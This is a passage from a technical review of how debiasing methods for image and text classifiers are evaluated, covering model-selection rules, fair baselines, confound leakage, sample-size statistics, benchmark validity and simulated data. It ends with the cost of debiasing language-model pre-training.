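
Suppose the candidates are the two simple classifiers from the section on test sets. One uses only the hospital, and the other uses only the lungs and is right 75 percent of the time. Classes and hospitals are balanced, and hospital and diagnosis agree in 95 percent of the validation cases.

| Selection rule | Hospital only | Lungs only | Candidate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
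| Average accuracy | 95% | 75% | Hospital only |
| Worst-class accuracy | 95% | 75% | Hospital only |
| Worst-group accuracy, groups set by hospital | 95% | 75% | Hospital only |
| Worst-group accuracy, groups set by hospital and diagnosis | 0% | 75% | Lungs only |
| Align-Conflict score | 0% | 75% | Lungs only |
| Average accuracy on unconfounded validation data | 50% | 75% | Lungs only |

Worst-class accuracy is the lower of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients. It fails here because the hospital is an equally good guide to both classes. The Align-Conflict score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*. It is the harmonic mean of a and c, the accuracies on agreeing and conflicting cases:

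Align-Conflict score = 2ac / (a + c)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low, so a high value of a cannot make up for a very low c. Computing the score requires a record of the confounder only for the validation cases. The score pools all conflicting cases, so it can hide a failure in one of the groups.

An engineer who corrects the data before training can also reweight the validation data so that agreeing and conflicting cases have equal total weight. If the confounder is recorded, this requires no information beyond what the training correction already uses. However, the reweighted score is noisier because a few conflicting cases can carry half the weight. With 10 conflicting cases out of 200, a model that is right 75 percent of the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for plain accuracy. The reweighting also relies on the same causal graph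 as the training correction. If the graph omits a confounder, neither correction removes its effect, and the validation score does not reveal the problem.

### What a poor rule costs

Lee and colleagues reviewed four earlier debiasing papers and found that three did not state how their authors chose hyperparameters and checkpoints. They then ran nine methods, including ordinary training, and applied two selection rules to the same kind of confounded validation set. The table gives the average accuracy of the nine methods on conflicting test cases.

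| Training data | Conflicting cases in training | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by Align-Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 33.3% | 52.1% |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 65.1% | 69.9% |
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 24.3% | 35.2% |
| Coloured digits | 20% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Faces, with age as label and gender as confounder | 0.5% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Faces, with age as label and gender as confounder | 20% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

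Changing the selection rule gained 19 points on the bird dataset with the same debiasing methods, but made little difference on the face dataset. A selection rule can only help if the candidate models include a less biased one.

The same experiments show that the choice of training data can make a method look better than it is. In the earlier papers, at most 5 percent of the training cases were conflicting. On the unbiased test sets for digits, faces and birds, three methods that need no knowledge of the confounder did worse than ordinary training when that share was 20 percent. On the faces, ordinary training scored 95.5 percent and the three methods scored between 83.6 and 91.0 percent.

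*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and over 10,000 models. On six datasets, it compared rules for choosing when to stop training with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. Groups were generally defined by label and confounder together. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the oracle, on average and on the CheXpert X-rays.

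| Quantity maximised on validation data | Average loss | Loss on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Worst-class F1 score | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that selecting models by worst-class accuracy is surprisingly effective when nobody has recorded the confounder, but the two-hospital example shows where this can fail. Worst-class accuracy helps when a model performs poorly on a rare class, and several of these datasets have very unequal classes. In the celebrity photographs, one label covers 85 percent of the images. When the confounding affects both classes equally, as in the chest X-rays of Gowda and colleagues, using the shortcut raises worst-class accuracy as much as it raises average accuracy.

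Joshi and colleagues report that poor hyperparameter selection can reduce worst-group accuracy by over 70 percent, even when the values come from carefully chosen ranges.

### Two validation cases per group

Knowing the groups is not enough if some of them are almost empty. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built small datasets of 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetrical versions, the confounder agreed with the label in 98 percent of cases, so each of the two minority groups had only eight training images and two validation images. The test sets were much larger, and most of them were balanced.

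On tissue slides from two hospitals, one uncorrected model scored 99.0 percent on the validation set but 55.3 percent on the balanced test set. Its test accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 9.2 percent.

Delzer and Bender therefore selected most of the corrected models by average group accuracy, which weights all four combinations of label and confounder equally. If a group has only two images, its accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and one changed prediction moves the average by 12.5 points. A model that is right about half of all conflicting cases has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority images correctly. If 16 such models make independent errors, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them does so. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that chance, but a long search can still find a model that classifies all four correctly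 by luck.

The study corrected models that were already trained, so its ranking of methods is weak evidence about debiasing before training, but its evidence on model selection applies more widely. One method, P-ClArC, estimates the direction in the network's internal values that represents the confounder, and removes it at a chosen layer. In recognising blond hair, with gender as the asymmetrical confounder, validation accuracy was highest when the direction was removed at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On images of ovarian follicles, the selected version scored 76.6 percent on the test, while a version that differed only in how it estimated the direction would have scored 81.1 percent.

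Errors in the group labels made selection harder still. Delzer and Bender also generated confounder labels by clustering maps that show which pixels the model relied on. For smiling faces with a watermark as the confounder, only 20 percent of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. RR-ClArC, a method that penalises sensitivity to the confounder's direction, then scored 57.0 percent, compared with 68.7 percent with true labels. Yet one of the 20 candidates with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels, so the correction had worked but selection on the validation data had picked the wrong candidate.

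Two images were sometimes enough to choose the best layer. On synthetic pictures of squares, with background brightness as the confounder, the layer with the best validation score also did best on the test.

### Eighteen algorithms tuned in the same way

Tan and colleagues compared 18 algorithms and tried the same number of hyperparameter sets for each, 16 chosen at random per dataset. For each algorithm and dataset, they kept the set with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data and retrained the model with it using five random seeds.

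The confounder was the source of the text in three datasets, where the tasks were to detect hate speech, deaths in hospital, and drug abuse in clinical notes. In three others, it was an attribute: the patient's sex, a mention of Black identity, or whether the text was fiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy under the reversed correlation, averaged over each set of three.

| Algorithm | Source as confounder | Attribute as confounder |
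|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Upsampling | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LISA | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| The other 13 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.42 |

A paper that compared DFR only with ordinary training could correctly report gains of 0.03 and 0.14, but discarding data, the simplest correction, gains 0.08 and 0.24. Beating ordinary training is therefore weak evidence for a new method.

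The comparison also suggests that some gains may come from balancing the data. DFR includes downsampling because it retrains a network's last layer on a balanced subset. LISA blends pairs of examples that share a label or a source, and Tan and colleagues cite an argument that this may help by implicitly balancing the data. Evaluators should therefore compare a method that has several parts with its balancing step alone.

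Even the best-scoring methods could produce poor classifiers. When predicting deaths in hospital, ordinary training scored 0.37, while upsampling and downsampling both scored 0.47. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the models were still of little use despite the 0.10 gain.

Ordinary training still failed when the team chose the checkpoint using the test distribution. This isn't possible in practice, but the result shows that a better stopping rule would not have been enough. Better hyperparameters might still have helped, because the team had fixed them using confounded validation data before choosing the checkpoint.

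That validation rule may also have put the more complex methods at a disadvantage. If the groups were the sources alone, as seems likely, it favoured models that used the shortcut. The settings chosen for MMD, which penalises differences between the sources' internal representations, are consistent with this. The search covered penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10, and the chosen value was about 0.1 on five of the six datasets, as one would expect if stronger debiasing lowered the validation score. This evidence is only suggestive, because each random draw also changed the learning rate, and another method, IRM, ended up with a very strong penalty on some datasets. Upsampling and downsampling remove the correlation from the training data whatever the other settings are, so a biased selection rule can harm them less.

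### Unequal help

Equal search budgets matter because a search alone can produce a gain. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 5 points. If selection works perfectly, the best of 16 settings will score on average about 9 points above a single default setting, and the best of four about 5 points above it.

Tan and colleagues left back-door adjustment out of their main table, partly because it performed worse than the other algorithms. They had run it with default hyperparameters but tuned ordinary training with the full search. Back-door adjustment still did better than ordinary training on two of the five datasets for which they report it. On one of them, where the confounder was the patient's sex, it scored 0.39 against 0.28. On notes about drug abuse it scored 0.52 against 0.83, and tuning might or might not have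 closed that gap.

Delzer and Bender searched at least 52 combinations of settings for P-ClArC, covering 13 layers, two classes from which to estimate the confounder's direction and two ways of estimating it. They tried five values of one setting for Group DRO and used a fixed configuration for DFR. A longer search can find better settings, but with so few validation images it also gave more opportunities to select a model that scored well by chance.

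Methods can also receive different information. In that study, counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It makes small changes to images until the model changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the true label has changed, and adds the images whose label is still the same to the training data. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the spurious correlation, and no other method had access to such a model. The result may show how much expert feedback helps, but it does not show that the method uses the same information better than the other methods do.

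Giving every method the same data can also be unfair. DFR works best with balanced data that the network has not seen. To keep the comparison equal, Delzer and Bender gave DFR a balanced subset of the original training images, only 32 on most datasets. The network usually classified all of these correctly, so retraining had almost no errors to learn from. On the follicle dataset, where DFR had 372 images and the network still made mistakes, average group accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.7 percent.

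### Baselines from other papers

Copying baseline scores from earlier papers saves computing time but is risky, because published scores for the same method can differ widely. For ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0 percent in the original study by Sagawa and colleagues, 69.1 percent in Yang and colleagues and 80.1 percent in Joshi and colleagues. On the celebrity photographs, the two later studies report 57.6 and 78.7 percent.

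The 78.7 percent for ordinary training is higher than the 74.1 percent reached by the best debiasing method in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues. A team that reproduced this baseline and compared it with the older table could mistake it for a new debiasing method. One difference is that Joshi and colleagues selected models using known groups in the validation data, whereas Yang and colleagues assumed in that comparison that nobody had recorded the confounder.

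The same method name may refer to different procedures in two papers. When groups were not recorded, Yang and colleagues ran group DRO on classes instead, and it scored 73.1 percent on Waterbirds. It scored 85.7 percent in the study by Joshi and colleagues, where it used the true groups.

Small details of training can also change a baseline's score. For ordinary training, Tan and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples from each source in every batch. Without this step, and with default hyperparameters, ordinary training scored 0.42 on hate speech instead of 0.51. That difference of 0.09 is larger than the 0.07 gain from upsampling on the same dataset. A new method and its baselines should therefore run in the same code, on the same splits and with the same selection rule.

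### Leaks between datasets, and from the confounder

Little and Badawy advise against putting copies of the same observation in both the training and test data, and the same applies to validation data. If copies of the rare patients' scans are in both the training and validation data, checkpoints that have memorised those patients will score well, so the engineer may train for too long. A test set without such copies would show the poor result but not its cause.

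The engineer should divide the patients before resampling and compute the training weights from the training patients alone. Hospitals often have several records for one patient, so the engineer must divide the data by patient, not by record. Tan and colleagues' toolkit does this automatically.

Corrections that change the inputs can leak information in a stranger way. Feature regression, which Spisak used on brain scans, subtracts the part of each input that the confounder predicts. Take an input that is 0 or 1 at random and has nothing to do with the hospital or the disease. In a finite sample, chance will usually produce a small difference between the hospitals, say 0.02. The correction then subtracts 0.02 from every value at hospital 1:

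| | Possible values before correction | Possible values after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Hospital 1 | 0 and 1 | −0.02 and 0.98 |

A decision tree can now identify the hospital perfectly from an input that previously carried no information about it. If the hospital matches the diagnosis in 95 percent of cases, accuracy on confounded data rises from 50 to 95 percent. This is confound leakage, in which removing a confounder adds information about the label. A check for linear correlation would not detect the leakage, because the average of the input is now the same at both hospitals.

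A higher score on confounded data after such a correction is therefore a reason to test on unconfounded data, where the tree's accuracy would fall back to 50 percent. The higher score does not prove leakage, because removing irrelevant variation between hospitals can also make the disease easier to detect. Resampling and reweighting do not change the inputs, so they cannot leak information in this way.

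### How much 25 cases can show

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent cases is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 25 conflicting cases and an accuracy of 75 percent, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 25), or 8.7 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 17 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way at the same accuracy would take about 290 conflicting cases. A confounded test set with an agreement rate of 0.95 would need about 5,800 cases to contain that many.

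Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards in small samples, because it is the accuracy of whichever group happened to score lowest. If a model's true accuracy is 75 percent in each of two groups of 25, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 70 percent. Choosing the best of several models biases the score upwards. If 16 models each have a true accuracy of 75 percent and their errors are independent, the best score on 25 validation cases will average about 90 percent. The chosen model's validation score should therefore never be reported as its result.

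Joshi and colleagues took the three settings with the best validation scores, ran each with three seeds and reported the best average. If they compared those averages on test scores, they chose the model partly on test data.

Random seeds are another source of error. The 69.1 percent that Yang and colleagues report for ordinary training on Waterbirds is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for that average is about 57 to 81 percent, which includes both the 60.0 and the 80.1 percent from the other studies. On the celebrity photographs the standard deviation was only 0.8 points, so seeds cannot explain the 21-point gap there.

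Testing both models on the same cases makes a comparison more precise. Suppose a debiased model is right on 19 of 25 conflicting cases and its baseline on 15, a gain of 16 points. If the two had been tested on different patients, the standard error of the difference would be 13 points. On the same patients, the debiased model might be right on five cases that the baseline gets wrong, and wrong on one that the baseline gets right. The standard error would then be about 9 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22 percent of the time.

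## Injected confounders, real confounders and benchmark validity

A fair comparison is still of little use if its data lack the kind of bias that debiasing methods are used on in practice. Researchers can get a confounder with known values and an adjustable correlation by altering real images, sampling images from real sources at chosen rates, or simulating whole images.

| Approach | Example | What researchers control | What else changes with U |
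|---|---|---|---|
| Altering images | X-rays rotated by 90 degrees | The correlation and the exact change to each image | Only side effects of the change |
| Sampling real sources | X-rays from two hospitals | The correlation | Everything that differs between the sources |
| Simulating images | Brain scans made from a template | The correlation, the confounder's effect and the disease's effect | Small errors in the simulation |

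### Altering real images

Gowda and colleagues rotated an image by 90 degrees if the confounder U was 1 and left it upright if U was 0. They did this with celebrity photographs labelled by gender and NIH chest X-rays labelled for atelectasis. Little and Badawy used the brightness of handwritten digits in the same way. Rotating an X-ray doesn't change the patient, the scanner or the diagnosis, so counterfactual invariance is easy to test directly.

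An alteration may still make signs of disease harder for a network to recognise, even if it is unrelated to the diagnosis. Rotating an X-ray changes the angle at which these signs appear, and a large change in brightness can erase faint detail. Reporting accuracy on unconfounded data separately for each value of U would reveal such effects.

Injected confounders are often very easy to learn. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (2024), researchers added geometric shapes to the backgrounds of dog photographs so that the shape indicated the label. An ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 0.926 with the shapes present and 0.419 without them. A network designed to ignore backgrounds scored about 0.55 with the shapes, without them, and when they indicated the wrong label. The look of a real hospital's images is rarely one clean feature like this,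 so success against injected shapes or rotation is only preliminary evidence that a method works on real confounders.

### Sampling real hospitals and countries

Gowda and colleagues also built three datasets from real sources:

| Dataset | Task | U = 1 | U = 0 | Unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
| PovertyMap | Tell from satellite images whether an area's asset index is above the median | Malawi, Tanzania | Kenya, Nigeria | 19 other countries |
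| MIMIC-CXP | Find atelectasis in chest X-rays | Boston | Stanford | NIH |

On unseen sources, as on the known ones, Simple's scores fell on all three datasets as the training correlation grew, while the scores of upsampling and causal bootstrapping stayed about the same. Gowda and colleagues show the Camelyon17 and PovertyMap results only in plots.

These experiments are more realistic than rotation, but the researchers controlled only how often each source occurred with each label. Hospitals may differ in their patients, scanners and staining methods. Countries differ in landscape and building materials, and the same kind of roof might suggest wealth in one country and poverty in another. Balanced sampling stops the country from predicting wealth, but wealth can still look different from one country to another. A network might need to identify the country to interpret the roof, so a drop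 in its score would be hard to attribute to a failed correction.

### What success at an unseen source shows

Gowda and colleagues take the stable scores on unseen sources as a sign that the corrected models learned associations that hold everywhere. But the X-ray results showed that testing on a single new source does not reveal whether a model relies on the difference between the known sources. Camelyon17 has the same limit, since every unseen slide comes from hospital 5.

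PovertyMap's unseen set is more revealing because it combines many countries. The ideal two-clue classifier from the section on correlation strength shows why. Trained at q = 0.95, it would have an AUC of 0.83 at a single new hospital. Its AUC would fall to 0.67 if the test patients came from several new hospitals, half of which looked like hospital 1 and half like hospital 0, with no link to the diagnosis. In half of all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the hospitals would look alike, and the classifier would rank 83 percent of those pairs correctly. In a quarter of pairs, the hospital clue would point to the right answer, and the classifier would rank nearly all of them correctly. In the remaining quarter, the clue would point to the wrong answer, and the classifier would rank only about 2 percent correctly.

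Testing on several unseen sources can therefore reveal a shortcut that testing on only one would miss, provided that some of them resemble different training sources. Using more sources also makes the result depend less on luck, which can have a large effect when testing at a single new hospital.

### Simulated brain scans with an unbiased twin

Simulated images let researchers compare a biased dataset with an otherwise identical unbiased one. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) made 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans by deforming a single template. Each simulated person had a different overall brain shape, based on the variation among 50 real scans. The 1,000 people with the disease also had a local deformation in the left insular cortex.

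The confounder was a second local deformation, present in 70 percent of people with the disease and 30 percent of those without it. In the "near" dataset it was in the left putamen, next to the disease region, and in the "far" dataset it was in the opposite half of the brain. A third dataset contained the same people and disease effects but not the second deformation.

The team trained the same type of network on each dataset, using the same five random starting points and the same division into training, validation and test scans. It then compared the true positive rate (the share of sick people whom the network flags as sick) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy people whom it flags as sick) between people with and without the confounder. For each rate, the team took the gap between the two groups and subtracted the corresponding gap on the unbiased dataset. The table gives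 the results in percentage points.

| Method | True positive gap, near | False positive gap, near | True positive gap, far | False positive gap, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighing | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Separate models | −2.3 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −1.5 |

Reweighing, which weights each training scan by its group and diagnosis, is the closest of these methods to causal bootstrapping. It removed almost all of the gap but lowered accuracy on the near dataset from 87.7 to 84.3 percent. An uncorrected network trained and tested on the dataset's unbiased twin scored 84.8 percent, so almost all of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. Without the twin, the drop might look like damage caused by reweighing.

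The correlation was mild, however. By the formula given earlier, an agreement rate of 0.7 leaves an effective sample size that is 84 percent of the original, compared with 19 percent at 0.95. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well reweighing would work when very few cases conflict with the confounder.

Unlearning trains the network to diagnose the disease while making a second output unable to identify the confounder group. That output's accuracy fell to chance, yet large gaps remained in the near dataset. The network's diagnoses alone would still have identified the group in about 70 percent of cases, so the network had retained information about the group. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on the unbiased dataset from 84.8 to 79.3 percent.

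The last method trains a separate model for each group, and its small relative gaps are misleading. On the near dataset, these models flagged 93 percent of sick people with the confounder and 72 percent of those without it, about the same gap as with no correction. The relative gap is small because the method produced a similar gap on the unbiased scans, which is subtracted. Stanley and colleagues attribute the gap to an imbalance between the training groups, since 70 percent of people were sick in one and 30 percent in the other. Maps of the brain regions that influenced the predictions would not have exposed the problem, since they looked much like the maps for unbiased data.

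The study covered one network architecture and one confounder at a time. The 2024 survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* notes that the simulation tool represents bias only as local deformations or artifacts in image intensity, whereas real scans contain many interacting confounders. Stanley and colleagues did not intend the simulated groups to represent real populations.

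### Newer simulations and generated images

In *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026) extended the tool so that users can specify a causal graph and turn it into volume changes in chosen brain regions. The volumes missed their targets by 0.3 to 2.66 percent, and other regions changed by 0.034 to 0.397 millilitres on average. Even in a simulation, regions other than the intended one can therefore change with U. The researchers also tested five methods that infer causal graphs from data and found that they had limited ability to reject spurious links, so data alone may not be enough to get the graph for causal bootstrapping.

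Simulation can also make a confounder easier or harder to see without changing how often it occurs. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) used two versions of a dataset, each with the confounder in 156 of 312 scans, but the average setting for deformation size was twice as high in one version as in the other. Varying visibility this way would complement the usual sweep of correlation strength.

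Another use is to check the image generators that some tests of counterfactual invariance rely on. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) simulated the correct result of an edit, compared generated images with it, and found failures in two leading generators.

In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to change features of chest X-rays associated with self-reported race, and tested whether models' diagnoses changed. On artificial data with known answers, their test flagged 96.1 percent of biased models, but also 22.0 percent of models that were nearly invariant. On two X-ray collections, the rates were about 96 and 15 percent. Real X-rays have no known answers, however, so the measure of how biased each model was also relied on the generator,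 and a flaw in the generator could affect both the test and the standard for judging it.

When researchers have built a bias into a model, testing it on synthetic images can lead to the same conclusion as testing it on real ones. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) examined which patient characteristics best predicted a drop in performance for two such models. The importance scores from synthetic and real images had correlations of 0.993 and 0.919 for the two models. This is encouraging for testing known biases, but it is little evidence that synthetic images would reveal unknown ones.

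### When benchmarks disagree

A method can also look good on one established benchmark and poor on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of photos of objects in different contexts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

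Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should have three properties:

- Ordinary training fails: it produces clearly different accuracies in different groups.
- The benchmark separates methods: they get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark agrees with similar ones: it ranks methods much as they do, and differently from dissimilar benchmarks.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one network in the ordinary way and another with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. On the test group with the worst accuracy, they calculate

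K = log [P(labels | inputs, reweighted network) / P(labels | inputs, ordinary network)]

A high K means the reweighted network gives the true labels a much higher probability. K reflects how strong the correlation is, how easily the network detects the confounder and how hard the real task is. In altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation or obscured the birds. It fell when they obscured a background correlated with the label.

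The table gives results for ten of their eleven benchmarks. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. A higher agreement score means agreement with other benchmarks falls faster as the difference in K grows.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
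| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (object backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
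| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI fail only the third. The failure of Animals vs. Plants is reassuring, because Bell and colleagues built it as a control in which the confounder, the continent, was too hard to detect to be useful. The failure of MultiNLI matters because group DRO's lead over simple subsampling in an earlier comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues came entirely from that benchmark.

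The case against MultiNLI has a weakness. Bell and colleagues say that K values from image and text networks are not comparable, but they had only two text benchmarks, so MultiNLI's agreement score must also depend on comparisons with image benchmarks. The high scores for Waterbirds and Citybirds also need caution, because Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with different backgrounds, and agreement between the two could have raised both scores.

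K also favours methods that balance the data, because it measures how much reweighting helps. Such methods are likely to work on a benchmark chosen for its high K. Bell and colleagues got almost the same K values when they replaced reweighting with group DRO, but that method also uses the recorded groups. A high K is therefore good evidence that a benchmark contains bias to remove, but weaker evidence that the benchmark is a fair test of different kinds of method.

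They suggest choosing a method by calculating K for one's own data and taking the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result on five of eight datasets. Reweighting and resampling were among the four methods that did consistently well across benchmarks, which supports trying simple data corrections first.

### Real bias may be weaker and rarer

Benchmarks that agree with one another could still all differ from real data. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, describe bias by two quantities. The magnitude for a confounder value u measures how far the labels among cases with that value differ from the labels overall:

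Magnitude(u) = Σᵧ P(y) · ln [P(y) / P(y | u)]

Prevalence is the share of cases whose confounder value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 1 in common benchmarks. It was only 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS.

In the balanced two-hospital design of Gowda and colleagues, the magnitude is 0.83 at q = 0.95 and 0.05 at q = 0.65. The pooled NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays from the first section fall between these, at about 0.16 for Mount Sinai and 0.13 for NIH. The bias is much weaker than in the strongest experiment, but both magnitudes exceed 0.1, so the prevalence is 1. Low prevalence may be typical of confounders like skateboards, which most pictures lack, but it is less likely when the confounder is the hospital, because every image comes from one.

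The difference matters most for methods that try to detect the bias without a record of the confounder. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a first network to pick up the shortcut and then gives more weight to examples that this network gets wrong. Kuang and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, with these accuracies on balanced test data:

| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF |
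|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% |
| Weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% |

LfF helped only in the first case, which is the one benchmarks usually contain. When most examples carry no shortcut, the first network learns the real task from them and gets them right, so LfF gives these useful examples too little weight.

Resampling with a recorded confounder does not have this flaw, because the weights become equal when there is no correlation. Causal bootstrapping still has a small drawback in that case, because drawing as many scans as before with replacement leaves out about 37 percent of the originals. An evaluation should therefore include data with weak bias and with no bias, to measure any harm the correction does when it is not needed.

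### Two shortcuts at once

Most of these benchmarks vary one confounder, but real images can contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study two confounders at once. Each picture shows a city car or a country car, with a background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95 percent of pictures, and so does the object. The two matches are independent of each other, so neither the background nor the object matches the car in only 0.25 percent of pictures.

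Li and colleagues trained classifiers on all the pictures and on subsets balanced by background, object or both. The accuracies below are calculated from their published scores.

| Training data | Neither cue misleading | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 99% | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| Balanced by background | 95% | 94% | 56% | 57% |
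| Balanced by object | 96% | 33% | 96% | 31% |
| Balanced by both | 71% | 66% | 71% | 65% |

Balancing by background made the classifier robust to misleading backgrounds, but its accuracy fell by 30 points when only the object was misleading. Balancing by object caused a larger fall, of 49 points, when only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy would not have revealed either problem, because the lowest accuracy rose from 28 to 56 percent in one case and to 31 percent in the other.

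Li and colleagues interpret these falls as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, which is only partly right for the classifier balanced by background. Averaged over helpful and misleading backgrounds, a misleading object lowered accuracy by 33 points in the original classifier and 38 in the balanced one. The main change was that a helpful background could no longer make up for a misleading object. After balancing by object, the average drop caused by a misleading background rose from 37 to 64 points, so reliance on the background did increase.

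Subsampling also discards data, which could make any classifier worse at recognising cars. It keeps about 10 percent of the pictures when it balances one cue and 1 percent when it balances both, which probably explains the low accuracies in the last row. Lost data cannot fully explain the other falls, because group DRO keeps all the pictures and showed the same pattern. With only the background labelled, its accuracy fell 27 points below its in-distribution level when only the object was misleading, compared with 11 points for ordinary training.

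A test that varies one confounder would approve the classifier balanced by background. Suppose the evaluator changes the background's correlation and leaves the object's at 95 percent:

| Training data | Confounded | Unconfounded | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 98% | 89% | 81% |
| Balanced by background | 93% | 92% | 92% |

The corrected classifier has nearly equal scores and beats the baseline on both shifted sets, but it misclassifies 44 percent of the cars for which only the object is misleading. The result supports the narrow claim that the classifier no longer relies on the background.

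Testing every combination of cues would expose the problem, but someone must first know what the cues are. Li and colleagues found an unsuspected one in ImageNet, a long-used collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to test pictures of every kind, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. No carton pictures in the validation set had the watermark, so the ordinary test could not measure its effect on predictions.

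The watermark test combines the strengths of real and injected confounders, because the shortcut came from real data and the researchers could add it to any image. An evaluator of corrected X-ray models could do the same with hospital tokens or colour inversion, and could produce combinations that are too rare to collect. The evaluator can instead sample recorded cases for variables that nobody can edit convincingly, such as age or scanner type.

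## Judging debiased pre-training of language models

Most of the experiments described so far train a classifier many times, but pre-training a language model even once takes a lot of computation. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that a single pre-training run of BERT, a small model by current standards, takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). A method that acts on a finished model, such as the prompt method of Sheng and colleagues, can be compared with the untreated model, which already exists. When a method changes the pre-training corpus, the confounded baseline requires a second full run on the original text.

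The corpus also lacks the annotations that resampling requires. A language model learns to predict words from other words, so almost any word can be the label and almost any other can be the confounder. If "nurse" usually appears near "she", the model learns the association, along with thousands of others involving race, religion or age. Nobody has recorded these variables for every sentence, so engineers rely on word lists or other models to find the passages to change. Because the corpus contains so many correlations, no single reversed test set covers them all.

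### Small models as a stand-in for BERT

BabyLMs are language models trained on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. Trhlik and colleagues used one of them, LTG-Baseline, to test whether small models can replace BERT in debiasing research. LTG-Baseline takes about 30 GPU-hours to train.

The researchers measured bias by averaging the scores from two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both compare a stereotypical wording with an anti-stereotypical one, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical wording. An unbiased model scores 50. The researchers measured performance by averaging the scores from three tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

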